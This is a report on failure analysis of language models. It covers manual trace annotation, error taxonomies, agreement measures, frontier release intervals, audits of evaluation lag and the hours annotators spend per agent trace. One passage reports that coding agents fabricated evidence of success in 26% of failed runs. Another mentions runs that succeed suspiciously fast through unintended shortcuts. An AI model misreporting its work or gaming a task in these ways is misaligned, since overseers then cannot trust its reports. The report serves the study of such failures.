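# Keeping failure analysis in pace with frontier language model releases

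## What failure analysis is, and the argument from release speed

Failure analysis of a language model means finding inputs on which the model goes wrong, sorting those errors into recurring kinds, and explaining why they happen. It goes further than benchmarking, which measures a success rate on a fixed set of test questions. People have mostly done failure analysis by reading what models write, which is slow. Meanwhile, developers replace their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) every few months or faster. Some researchers conclude that understanding must fall behind, and that only analysis done by other models can catch up. Whether they are right depends on how often new models are released, how many hours people need for the analysis, how much one model's errors resemble its predecessor's, and how far anyone can trust an automated diagnosis.

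### What a score leaves out

The physics benchmark PHYBench contains this problem. Three identical balls touch on a smooth surface, a rope ties them together at the height of their centres, and a fourth identical ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P. What is the tension in the rope? The reference answer is √6P/18, or about 0.14P.

Suppose a model answers P/(3√2), about 0.24P. This is the outward horizontal force of the top ball on each lower one, so the model may have misread the question and reported the wrong force. Or it may have understood the question but used the cosine of 60° where the rope's geometry calls for 30°, which gives the same expression. The answer scores zero in both cases, so a developer who wants to fix the model has to read its working to find out which error it made.

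Some zeros result from errors in the grading or the test item, not in the model's answer. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit answers that six benchmarks had counted as wrong. On the rope problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the numerator and denominator by √6 gives the reference answer, but the grading program, which scores an expression by its edit distance from the reference, gave no credit. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of research calculations in theoretical physics, the graders first thought that the model Astra had failed several problems it had solved. The experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions.

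On the three benchmarks that draw on published exercises, Ansari and colleagues' auditors attributed 148 of 152 supposed failures to the grader or a defective question, and only four to the model. The auditors looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. Defective questions are likely to be concentrated among a strong model's consistent misses, so these figures don't give the error rate of physics benchmarks in general. But as frontier models make fewer real errors, false ones presumably make up a larger share of the failures left to read.

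Real errors can also be of an unexpected kind. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a language model to sort about 7,000 wrong answers, from 83 models on 35 datasets, into 17 categories. On three benchmarks regarded as hard because of the reasoning they demand, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. The models had, for example, miscalculated, miscounted, or left out something the question required. The 44% figure includes any mistakes the language model made in sorting.

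### Cases, modes, traces and judges

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that apply across failure analysis. The target model, whose failures are under study, receives an input x and returns an output f(x). A verifier V compares that output with a reference answer and returns 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. A failure case is a single x for which V returns 0. A failure mode is a set of failure cases that share a mechanism or cause, so it describes how the model fails and not merely the topic of the questions. Both definitions depend on the accuracy of V, as the rope problem shows.

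WorkBench, a set of 690 simulated office tasks, illustrates the difference. Styles and Miller (2026) ran it on 24 models in *WorkBench Revisited*. Most of its search tools return at most five results, and their documentation warns of the limit. A model that receives five calendar events sometimes assumes it has seen them all and acts on an incomplete list. One task that goes wrong this way is a failure case. "Trusts a truncated search result" is a failure mode, and it can cover tasks about email and customer records that look nothing like the calendar task. A failure taxonomy is a catalogue of such modes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) requires each entry to have a name, a description and a pattern of evidence that lets a reader recognise it.

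WorkBench tests agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. An agent's final answer shows little about where the agent went wrong, so analysts read its trace, which is the full record of one run, including the instructions, the model's visible reasoning, each tool call, each tool reply and the output. Researchers also call this a log, transcript or trajectory. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends keeping the grader's input, rubric and decision in the same record. Without them, nobody could later discover that the grader was at fault.

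An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether an output is correct or shows a given behaviour. Judges came into use partly because simpler programs miss too much. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that searching traces for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in varied language and the wording changes between model generations. A judge is one component of an automated analyst, our term for any model-based system that searches for, sorts or explains a target model's failures.

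### How people do it by hand

The manual procedure comes from grounded theory, a method social scientists have used for six decades, in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of starting with a checklist. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes why people accept the labour: counts of steps and successes are easy to collect over thousands of traces but explain little, while human reading explains a good deal but takes a lot of work.

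An analyst begins by choosing which traces to read. Dubois and colleagues advise including passes as well as failures, long and short runs, runs that hit a length limit, and runs that succeeded suspiciously fast, since those may involve an unintended shortcut. Such a sample turns up more kinds of failure than a random one would, but its counts can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

The next step is to read the traces. In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators read each trace step by step and wrote a memo for each failure, with the step number, a short description tied closely to the text, and a reason. They also marked the critical failure step, the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. Because errors propagate, the last failure in a trace is usually a symptom of an earlier one. For the same reason, Husain and Shankar (2025) advise beginners to note the first failure in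 each trace in their guide for practitioners, *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*.

The analyst then groups similar notes into categories and defines each one. Qualitative researchers call the note-taking open coding and the grouping axial coding. The analyst tests the categories on new traces, splitting, merging or rewording them until further reading turns up nothing new, which is called saturation. Husain and Shankar suggest roughly 100 varied traces as a rule of thumb. That number is meant for debugging a single application, and a general-purpose model might need far more.

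So far the taxonomy may reflect only one person's habits of reading. To check it, several people independently apply the definitions to another sample and compare labels. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, which studies agents that carry out whole research projects, from the idea to the written report. Their experts arrived at 45 failure patterns. Three of the experts labelled a sample of 50 of the 800 traces and sharpened the categories where they disagreed. They were satisfied after five rounds of this.

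The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out along with its rivals:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement. The correction for chance matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 traces as showing a failure, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. James notes that verbal grades for kappa, such as "substantial", rest on thresholds that not everyone accepts.

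Fei and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.85 in their last round. That is high, but the three annotators had spent four rounds settling the definitions among themselves, and a newcomer with the same written taxonomy might do worse. Kappa also measures only whether annotators agree, and they can agree on a wrong explanation.

### The argument from release speed

Huang and colleagues open their paper, which presents a program that searches for failures automatically, by saying that "models rapidly evolve and static evaluations fall behind". They add that a model's errors shift as the model changes, so a fixed test will tend to miss new weaknesses. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a slightly different reason for building Bloom, a tool that generates tests of a chosen behaviour. Good evaluations take a long time to develop, and then become obsolete because they leak into the training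 data of later models or because models become too capable for them. With Bloom, the company produced four sets of tests in only a few days. (Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs, which is less than failure analysis as defined above.) Schwettmann (2025) states the hopeful half of the argument most plainly, in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Schwettmann's research group, Transluce, started from the idea that people can "keep pace with capabilities" by training specialised models to oversee other systems and continuously measure how close a deployed system is to failure.

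Behind these remarks lies an argument with several premises, and different evidence bears on each.

The argument from release speed starts from the claim that developers replace models at short intervals. Dated lists of releases can show whether this is true, but the answer depends on whose releases are counted. A company that has built its product on one developer's models has to keep up with only that developer. A public institute that wants to understand whatever models people are using has to keep up with every developer, so it faces new models at much shorter intervals.

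The argument's next premise is that human analysis needs a roughly fixed amount of labour, because people do not read faster when the model under study improves. The work may even be growing, since Dubois and colleagues observe that longer and more complex evaluations have made manual analysis harder. Fei and colleagues call hand-labelling all 800 of their traces prohibitively expensive, and *Failure as a Process* (2026) uses the same words about 1,794 traces with more than 63,000 steps in total. Researchers who have done the work deserve some credence, but whether the expense is prohibitive depends on the budget. Records of hours per trace would be better evidence.

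The argument also depends on findings going out of date. Carry-over is the share of findings about one model that still hold for its successor. If everything carried over, studying one model thoroughly would be enough, however fast the releases came. Comparisons of successive models on the same tasks suggest that some findings carry over and others do not. Styles and Miller re-examined the six largest sources of error that the WorkBench team had found in 2024. By 2026, three had disappeared in the best models, one had almost disappeared, and two had become less common. This is weak evidence about carry-over from one release to the next, because the comparison spans two years and many releases, and part of the change came from a better interface between model and tools. The mix of errors can change too. On questions in quantum field theory, *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics,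 yet Gaps Remain* (2026) found that weaker models mostly applied the wrong physics, whereas stronger ones usually had the physics right but made a calculation error or answered a different question from the one posed. A finding can also go out of date without a new release. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with nested exceptions, reports that specific failures changed between months though the developer had announced no new version.

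These premises are meant to show that the model in use is always the least understood. This is almost trivially true on release day, because nobody outside the developer has had time to study the new model. The interesting claim is that analysts still have not caught up when the next model arrives. One kind of evidence for this is evaluation lag, the time between the release of the newest model a study tests and the study's publication.

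The proposed remedy also assumes that automated analysts become cheaper and better as models improve. Prices can show whether they become cheaper, but testing whether they become better requires experiments that compare an analyst's diagnoses with those of human experts, ideally with several generations of model as the analyst. Even an analyst that improves could still fall behind the models it studies, because those models are improving too and their remaining errors may be subtler and buried in longer traces.

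### When people can keep up

The human side of the argument reduces to one inequality. People keep up with releases if

n × h × (1 − c) ≤ W × T

Both sides are in hours of human work. On the left, n is the number of traces someone has to read to understand a new model from scratch, and h is the total person-hours per trace, so independent labelling by two people doubles h. The carry-over c runs from 0, where nothing learned about the old model holds for the new one, to 1, where everything does. On the right, W is the number of hours the available analysts can give each week, and T is the number of weeks between releases.

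Of these quantities, n depends most on what an analyst wants to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure mode that occurs in a fraction p of traces, an analyst must read about 3/p randomly chosen traces, so n doubles when p halves. A team that cares only about common annoyances may easily satisfy the inequality when a team looking for rare, dangerous behaviour in the same model cannot.

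Dividing the left side by W gives the number of weeks the analysts need to catch up, n × h × (1 − c)/W. If that is less than T, the newest model is poorly understood at first, then well understood until its replacement arrives, so "always the least understood" is an exaggeration. If it is more than T, the analysts never finish with one model before the next appears. Fast releases alone therefore do not establish the conclusion. A short T is harmless if c is high enough or if W grows enough, and as far as the arithmetic goes, hiring more analysts would answer the argument.

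The factor (1 − c) understates the analysts' work by assuming that they know in advance which old findings still hold and can skip them. They have to test the old findings on the new model, which takes time even if every one still holds. Re-running a known failure case is usually quicker than discovering it was, so carry-over still saves some work.

Automation can reduce either n or h in the inequality. Husain and Shankar recommend that a person annotate at least 30 traces unaided, then have a model search the rest for likely instances of the same failures. This lowers n because the person no longer reads all the traces in order. In *Failure as a Process*, a model drafted the labels with supporting evidence, but two people still reviewed each complete trace before settling on the labels. Such a draft can shorten the writing, but h cannot fall below the time it takes to read a trace because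 people still do all the reading.

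## Counts of model releases and the age of models in published studies

The argument from release speed depends on how much time passes between a model and its successor. Most of the release dates come from developers' announcements. Anthropic's *Release notes* cover every Claude launch since August 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) dates the model in its title. The dates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from a news report, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

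### Flagship releases at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table lists only flagships, meaning each new version in a company's top line of models. Anthropic's top line was Opus until June 2026, when the company introduced Fable above it.

| Anthropic | Date | Days since previous | OpenAI | Date | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | – | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – |
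| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 | GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 |
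| | | | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 |
| **Median interval** | | **71.5** | | | **56** |

So an analyst who follows one of these companies has roughly eight to ten weeks per flagship. The medians depend a little on judgements about which models to count. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model, and excluding it raises OpenAI's median to 66.5 days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 belongs to a cheaper line than Opus, but Epoch scores it above Opus 4.1, the flagship at the time. Including it lowers Anthropic's median to 56 days.

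The table shows little sign of acceleration at OpenAI, whose first three intervals total 182 days, as do its last three. Anthropic's intervals got shorter until June 2026, but the next was 84 days. Each company has only six or seven intervals, so neither pattern is strong evidence.

### From a day and a half to three and a half months

An analyst who follows both companies has much less time between releases, with a median interval of 22.5 days when the two columns are merged into one list. Adding more developers shortens the interval further. Releases also sometimes bunch together, as when OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek each released a model between 13 November and 1 December 2025, a span of 18 days in Epoch's data. Such bunching is a poor guide to any one developer's usual pace. For example, Google DeepMind's release in that period, Gemini 3 Pro, came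 154 days after the last version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Including smaller models raises the count further. With the Sonnet and Haiku lines and the later Opus 5, Anthropic had twelve launches between August 2025 and September 2026, at a median interval of 39 days. The highest count comes from a post on an investor's blog, *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026), which found that major developers had released about 20 models a month since November 2025, or one every day and a half. Few people would need to analyse all of them. Google's two releases on 30 June 2026, for example, were a video generator and an image generator.

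A much stricter rule is to count a model only if it took the lead in overall capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, on a scale where GPT-5 has 150. OpenAI's o1 held the highest score in December 2024. By November 2025, six more models had each set a new record, at a median interval of 56.5 days. Some of the records were marginal. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by a third of a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Tunguz used a different index, counted only gains of three points or more, and found a median interval of about three and a half months.

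None of the six record-setters in that period was a Claude model, so someone who studied only those six would have learned nothing about one of the main families of models in use.

Published counts also differ on whether releases are speeding up. A blog analysis, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), counted flagships and major upgrades at five developers from the start of 2023 to June 2026. The yearly rate had roughly tripled at Anthropic and more than doubled at OpenAI. It was steady at DeepSeek and flat at Google until a burst in 2026, and Meta had released no frontier model since April 2025. Tunguz found a flat trend, but counted models of every size and started only in November 2025. The two results are compatible, since a rate could have doubled over three years and held steady for the last nine months.

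The compilers of both counts chose their own rules for what to include, so the counts are better treated as leads than as measurements. SwiftAlerts' count nearly agrees with the table where the two overlap. For the year to June 2026, it has six Anthropic releases and five OpenAI releases, and the table has six of each.

### Models that change, disappear or stay in use

Release dates also don't capture every change to a model. According to OpenAI's notes, the company reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on 10 January 2026 because users preferred faster answers. The change accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too, which people choose for hard problems, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. Traces that an analyst collected under that setting between those dates came from a model that thought for less time than it had in December, under the same name. A similar change could explain why the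 failures reported in *Confidently Wrong* changed between months without a new version.

Analysts can also lose access to a model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch and restored it on 1 July, so outsiders could not use it for 19 of the 84 days before its successor came out.

Developers usually keep an old model available for some time after releasing a new one. GPT-5.1 had a successor after 28 days but stayed in ChatGPT for 118. OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for August 2026, more than 16 months after its release, and kept the model available to software developers. A failure analysis that arrives two releases late is still useful to anyone running the old model, and that may be many people. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models, Tunguz found that about 84% of the text processed by the most popular models went to models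 that scored well below the best available. That figure excludes the developers' own services, where use of the newest models is probably higher.

The value of T in the inequality between analysts' workload and their available hours therefore depends on which models they cover. Someone responsible for a product built on one company's flagship model has about two months between releases, and may be able to keep using the old model for longer. Someone trying to cover the leading models of several companies has three weeks or less.

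### Faster growth in capability

Epoch's data suggest that models have been improving faster, so short intervals between releases matter more than they would if each new model were nearly the same as the last. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the two years to December 2025 as over the two years before. Epoch dates the change to April 2024, about when developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

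Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this result more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later scores not used in the fitting. Three measures showed acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR (the length of task a model can complete half the time), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

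Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. A developer that releases an intermediate version every month adds more points to the chart than one that releases only the finished model, even if both reach the same capability on the same day. Epoch therefore repeated the analysis with values interpolated for every day between record-setting models, and its main conclusions held. A more serious limit is that the three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

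A capability score can't establish that findings about failures now expire faster, because a model can gain ten points with or without acquiring new kinds of mistake. If it only makes the same kinds of mistake less often, the old taxonomy still describes it.

### The capability gap in published evaluations

If the newest models are poorly understood, published studies are likely to be about older ones. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked this in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers on language models from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 112,303 candidates, keeping 18,574 that had tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For each paper, they compared the highest-scoring model it tested with the best model publicly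 available at the time of the test.

The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The best score rose by 11.7 points in the eleven months between o1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so at that pace 10.45 points is about ten months of progress. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication.

This calculation depends heavily on when the tests took place, but fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For all other papers, the audit assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the tests took place on the day of publication, the median gap would be 14.84 points, and if they took place a year earlier, it would be 3.83.

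Among the 746 scored papers that stated their test date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress at the same pace. This is much smaller than the 10.45-point figure. One explanation is that most studies run their tests well over 180 days before publication, so the audit compares them with models that did not yet exist. The one-year assumption gives a similar gap of 3.83 points, which supports this explanation. But papers that state their dates are unusual in other respects. Medical papers did so far more often than coding papers, and authors who are careful about dates may also be careful about choosing a recent model. The true median for the whole literature could lie anywhere between 3.52 and 10.45, and 10.45 looks more like a high estimate than a central one.

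The gap also varies widely around the median. In 17% of the papers it was zero, because the researchers had tested the best model on the market. In 983 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, and the median gap was 29.35 points. The most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026 was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. A few of the large gaps are probably labelling artefacts. Many papers report only that they tested "ChatGPT", which has run on a succession of models, and the audit counted these as GPT-3.5. When the audit instead used the publication date to guess the model, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

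The gap in points can also grow without researchers falling further behind in time. If a team always tests models that are six months old, its gap doubles when the frontier starts to climb twice as fast. Epoch found such a speed-up in 2024, so some of the growth of 4.07 points a year would be expected even with a constant delay.

### The age of models in medical research

An audit that measures the delay in time avoids this difficulty. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They searched titles and abstracts for model names and were able to calculate the evaluation lag, counted from the release of the newest model named, for 5,775 papers. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months)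 at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) by the second quarter of 2026.

Some increase in the mean lag was inevitable, because discontinued models keep getting older even if researchers don't change their practices. For example, the audit treats GPT-3.5 as a discontinued family, so a study of it published in 2026 has a lag two years longer than one published in 2024. To compare the actual rise with this inevitable one, Bin Tareaf and colleagues built a counterfactual in which each model family kept its 2023 share of papers, while the average lag within each family grew as it actually did.

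In the counterfactual the mean lag grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter and ends at 10.92. The actual growth was 0.329 per quarter. The fraction of the ageing that researchers avoided by moving to newer models is therefore

1 − 0.329/0.753 ≈ 0.56

or 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50 to 65%. A value of 100% would mean that the lag had stayed constant, and 0% that nobody had changed models. So medical researchers did switch to newer models, at a little over half the rate they needed in order not to fall further behind.

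The "ChatGPT" problem also affects this audit, which puts ChatGPT in the same family as GPT-3.5. Because 2,070 papers name one or the other, the lag in recent years may be too high. Other choices lower the estimate. For example, when a paper names "GPT-4", the audit assumes it used the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, which the researchers may never have used. In a stricter test limited to the 3,468 papers that name a family the audit lists as having releases in 2024 or later, which excludes ChatGPT, the lag still grew by 0.237 quarters per quarter.

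### Journal articles and preprints

In a much smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) measured these delays in days for 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. Iacono chose the studies to cover as wide a range of tasks and publication routes as possible. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. Because the selection wasn't random and Iacono selected and coded the studies alone, these medians can't be generalized to the whole field.

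OpenAI's median interval between flagships was also 56 days, so the typical preprint in this collection came out about when the next flagship would be expected. The typical journal article came out after 395 days, one day longer than the period covered by the table of releases above, in which Anthropic replaced its flagship six times and OpenAI seven times.

Peer review evidently accounts for much of the difference, though not always. One article appeared three days after the journal accepted it, and its newest model was about 287 days old. The newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old.

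### Slow research or old models

In all three audits, most published evaluations were of models that had been superseded. This may be because the evaluations take too long, but researchers may also start with an old model, and automated analysis would help much less with that.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that randomised trials in medicine are out of date because of which models they evaluate, not because of how long they take. Trials are the slowest kind of medical research, and the median trial in their data evaluated a model that was seven quarters old, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. But among papers about model families still under development, trials were only 0.02 quarters behind other empirical studies, with a confidence interval of about half a quarter either way. Of the trials that named a model, 62% studied a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

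The measurements don't fully support this argument. If a trial began in 2023 with GPT-3.5, a reasonable choice at the time, and reported its results in 2026, the audit records it as a study of a discontinued family. A delay caused entirely by slow research therefore looks like a poor choice of model. For families still under development, the audit treats a trial that tested an early version of GPT-4 as if it had tested the latest version available at publication, which removes much of the delay the comparison is supposed to detect. That group also included only 22 trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not rule out an effect of research timelines.

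*Frontier Lag* offers better evidence that researchers' choice of model matters. For papers that state their test date, the audit measures the gap on that date, so peer review cannot have contributed to the 3.52 points. The median team was already some way behind when it ran its tests. In about 4,000 papers, the developer already offered a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one tested. Most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. For papers without a stated test date, this count again relies on the 180-day assumption. Gringras and Salahshoor mention cost and access as possible reasons for using weaker models but do not try to measure them.

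The number of medical papers per quarter grew from 52 to 2,346 over the period, a 45-fold increase, but the lag grew too. A large part of the additional work went into models that were already old. A shortage of researchers does not explain this very well either, since so many extra studies would be expected to bring the average closer to the frontier. Hiring more analysts may therefore not solve the problem unless they work on new models.

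Automation could reduce only some of these delays. It would help a team that tests a current model and then spends six months reading outputs, but it wouldn't speed up a journal that takes a year to publish. A team that uses an old model to save money would benefit only if the automated analysis were cheap enough to leave money for a newer model.

### What evaluation studies can say about failure analysis

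All of this evidence concerns evaluation in general. The *Frontier Lag* audit included only papers with a quantitative result, and a typical one reports how often a model answers correctly. None of the audits separates out the papers that sort and explain a model's errors. Failure analysis involves more reading than scoring does, so its lag could well be longer. The audits also cover only published work, so they exclude what developers learn in private, including from tests before release, and what companies learn about models in their own products.

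A given lag may also matter less for failure analysis. We can infer little about GPT-5.5 from an accuracy figure for GPT-4o, but a description of how GPT-4o goes wrong might still apply. Iacono makes this distinction in a proposed scheme for judging how quickly different claims go out of date. Iacono rates claims about current capability and rankings as highly sensitive to a new release, but rates the sensitivity of error patterns as "variable" because a pattern can persist when the score changes. Iacono offers this as a judgement and has not tested it.

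The scheme recommends re-running a small set of representative failures on each successor model and stating which patterns should carry over. This takes far less work than a new study, but only three of the 40 studies clearly repeated any part of their evaluation on a newer model.

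## Records of the hours people spend on failure analysis

Whether people can keep up with new models depends partly on h, the person-hours needed to analyze each trace. This is easy to measure, but most researchers say only that manual annotation is expensive. Two datasets of agent runs from 2025 include times, and in both, a first careful reading took about half an hour.

### Half an hour per trace

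Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces for *TRAIL* from GAIA, whose questions an assistant has to research online, and SWE-Bench Lite, where it has to fix bugs in real software. Four annotators with debugging experience went through every model call and tool call in order. They recorded each error's location, category, evidence and impact, and also rated each run as a whole. They found 841 errors, nearly six per trace. A GAIA trace took them 30 minutes on average and a SWE-Bench trace 40. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, which raised the total to roughly 110 minutes per GAIA trace and 120 per SWE-Bench trace.

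Checking therefore took at least twice as long as annotating. In the 63 traces for which Deshpande and colleagues report the outcome, the checkers revised only 5 to 6% of the model and tool calls. Deshpande and colleagues treat this as high agreement, but a checker who sees an existing label may let it stand. Two people annotating the same trace independently would probably disagree more.

The annotators earned $12.66 per trace, or between $19 and $25 an hour. The first pass over the whole dataset cost about $1,900. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford this, although experts in a field such as theoretical physics would presumably charge far more.

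These times are probably too low for a full diagnosis. The annotators did not check traces against the web or other outside sources, which would have taken longer. They also can't have read the logs in full, because the average SWE-Bench log has more than 600,000 tokens, or roughly 450,000 words, and would take about 30 hours to read at an ordinary pace. Much of a raw log is presumably repeated text that a reader can safely skip, but someone who skips nearly all of it may miss an error.

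*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts divided the failures among themselves and labeled each with the agent responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. They then discussed the doubtful cases and checked one another's work. To label a failed web search, they had to open the sites the agent had visited and see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, an average of about 27 minutes per failure.

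Most of the 127 systems were teams of agents assembled by a program, and their runs had at most ten steps. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose runs could exceed 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues tested it on only 30 of the GAIA tasks because its long logs were so complex to annotate. The half-hour figure therefore covers only traces that people were willing to annotate, and h is likely to rise as agents work on longer tasks.

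### Why the decisive step is hard to find

The experts on Who&When were looking for the decisive error, which has a precise definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, let the agents continue correctly from there, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

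Nobody ran τ′, so the experts had to imagine what would have happened after the correction. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts also had to judge which mistake was serious enough to make the task fail, and Zhang and colleagues concede that this judgment can be subjective. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain.

Some runs have no single right answer. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined Who&When and found 14 GAIA cases with uncertain labels, partly because agents sometimes abandon one approach for another, and each attempt can contain its own decisive error.

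A decisive error also tends to occur well before anything looks wrong. *Failure as a Process* measured this delay in command-line coding agents, using 1,794 traces from seven models, each run in three agent programs on the same 89 tasks. In the 1,184 failed traces, annotators placed the decisive error at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. The runs had a median length of 27 steps.

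In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. GPT-5 continued as if the command had worked and built the entire site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, so a reader who starts there has to work back through 21 steps, most of which look fine.

Untested assumptions like this one were the most common cause of failure, at 31%. More broadly, in 58% of failures the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Such errors were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and agent program. A reader has to know what the task required and the computer's actual state to spot one. The agent's account may not help, since the agent fabricated evidence of success in 26% of the failed runs.

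*TrajAudit* (2026) describes a way to test annotators' labels. The annotators write a corrected version of the step they blame for a failure, and the agent resumes from there. If the agent then succeeds, the step probably contributed to the failure, though it may not be the only cause. This adds labour because somebody has to write a correction for every failure.

One resumed run can also mislead, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings. More than half of the 162 repeats failed. An agent that still fails after a correction may therefore have failed by chance, and the label may still be right.

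### More annotators, but not always agreement

Luan and colleagues also put a great deal of human effort into labelling 536 failed runs on web tasks. After training on examples, three annotators independently marked which of four symptoms each failure showed, which symptom was the main one, and where in the run the failure first became actionable. A fourth annotator then studied the run and the three answers, and wrote the final label. All three annotators had given exactly that label in 34.89% of cases, two in 23.13%, one in 23.32%, and none in 18.66%.

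These figures make the disagreement look worse than it was, because a match required the same answer to every question. All three annotators picked the same place in the run in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about whether a run showed "repeated or stalled progress", for which Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.37. It is often hard to say when a sensible retry becomes pointless repetition. The fourth annotator's labels may also be wrong. They changed 23 of the 210 labels on which the other three had agreed, and it is impossible to tell from the data who was right.

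Agreement on the location was much lower in longer runs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 computer science students annotate failed runs that averaged 156 steps, after a practice round on 100 of them. In 310 pairs of independent labels, the two students chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Two experts then settled the disagreements.

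Annotators in other studies agreed more closely. In *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, annotators agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of cases, and in *TrajAudit* they reached a kappa of 0.78. Length may explain part of the difference, since the traces in *TrajAudit* average only about 52 steps, but the tasks and the rules for what counts as one step also differ. People also seem to agree fairly reliably on the simpler question of whether a run failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), another study of agents that operate computers, kappa on that question was between 0.77 and 0.88.

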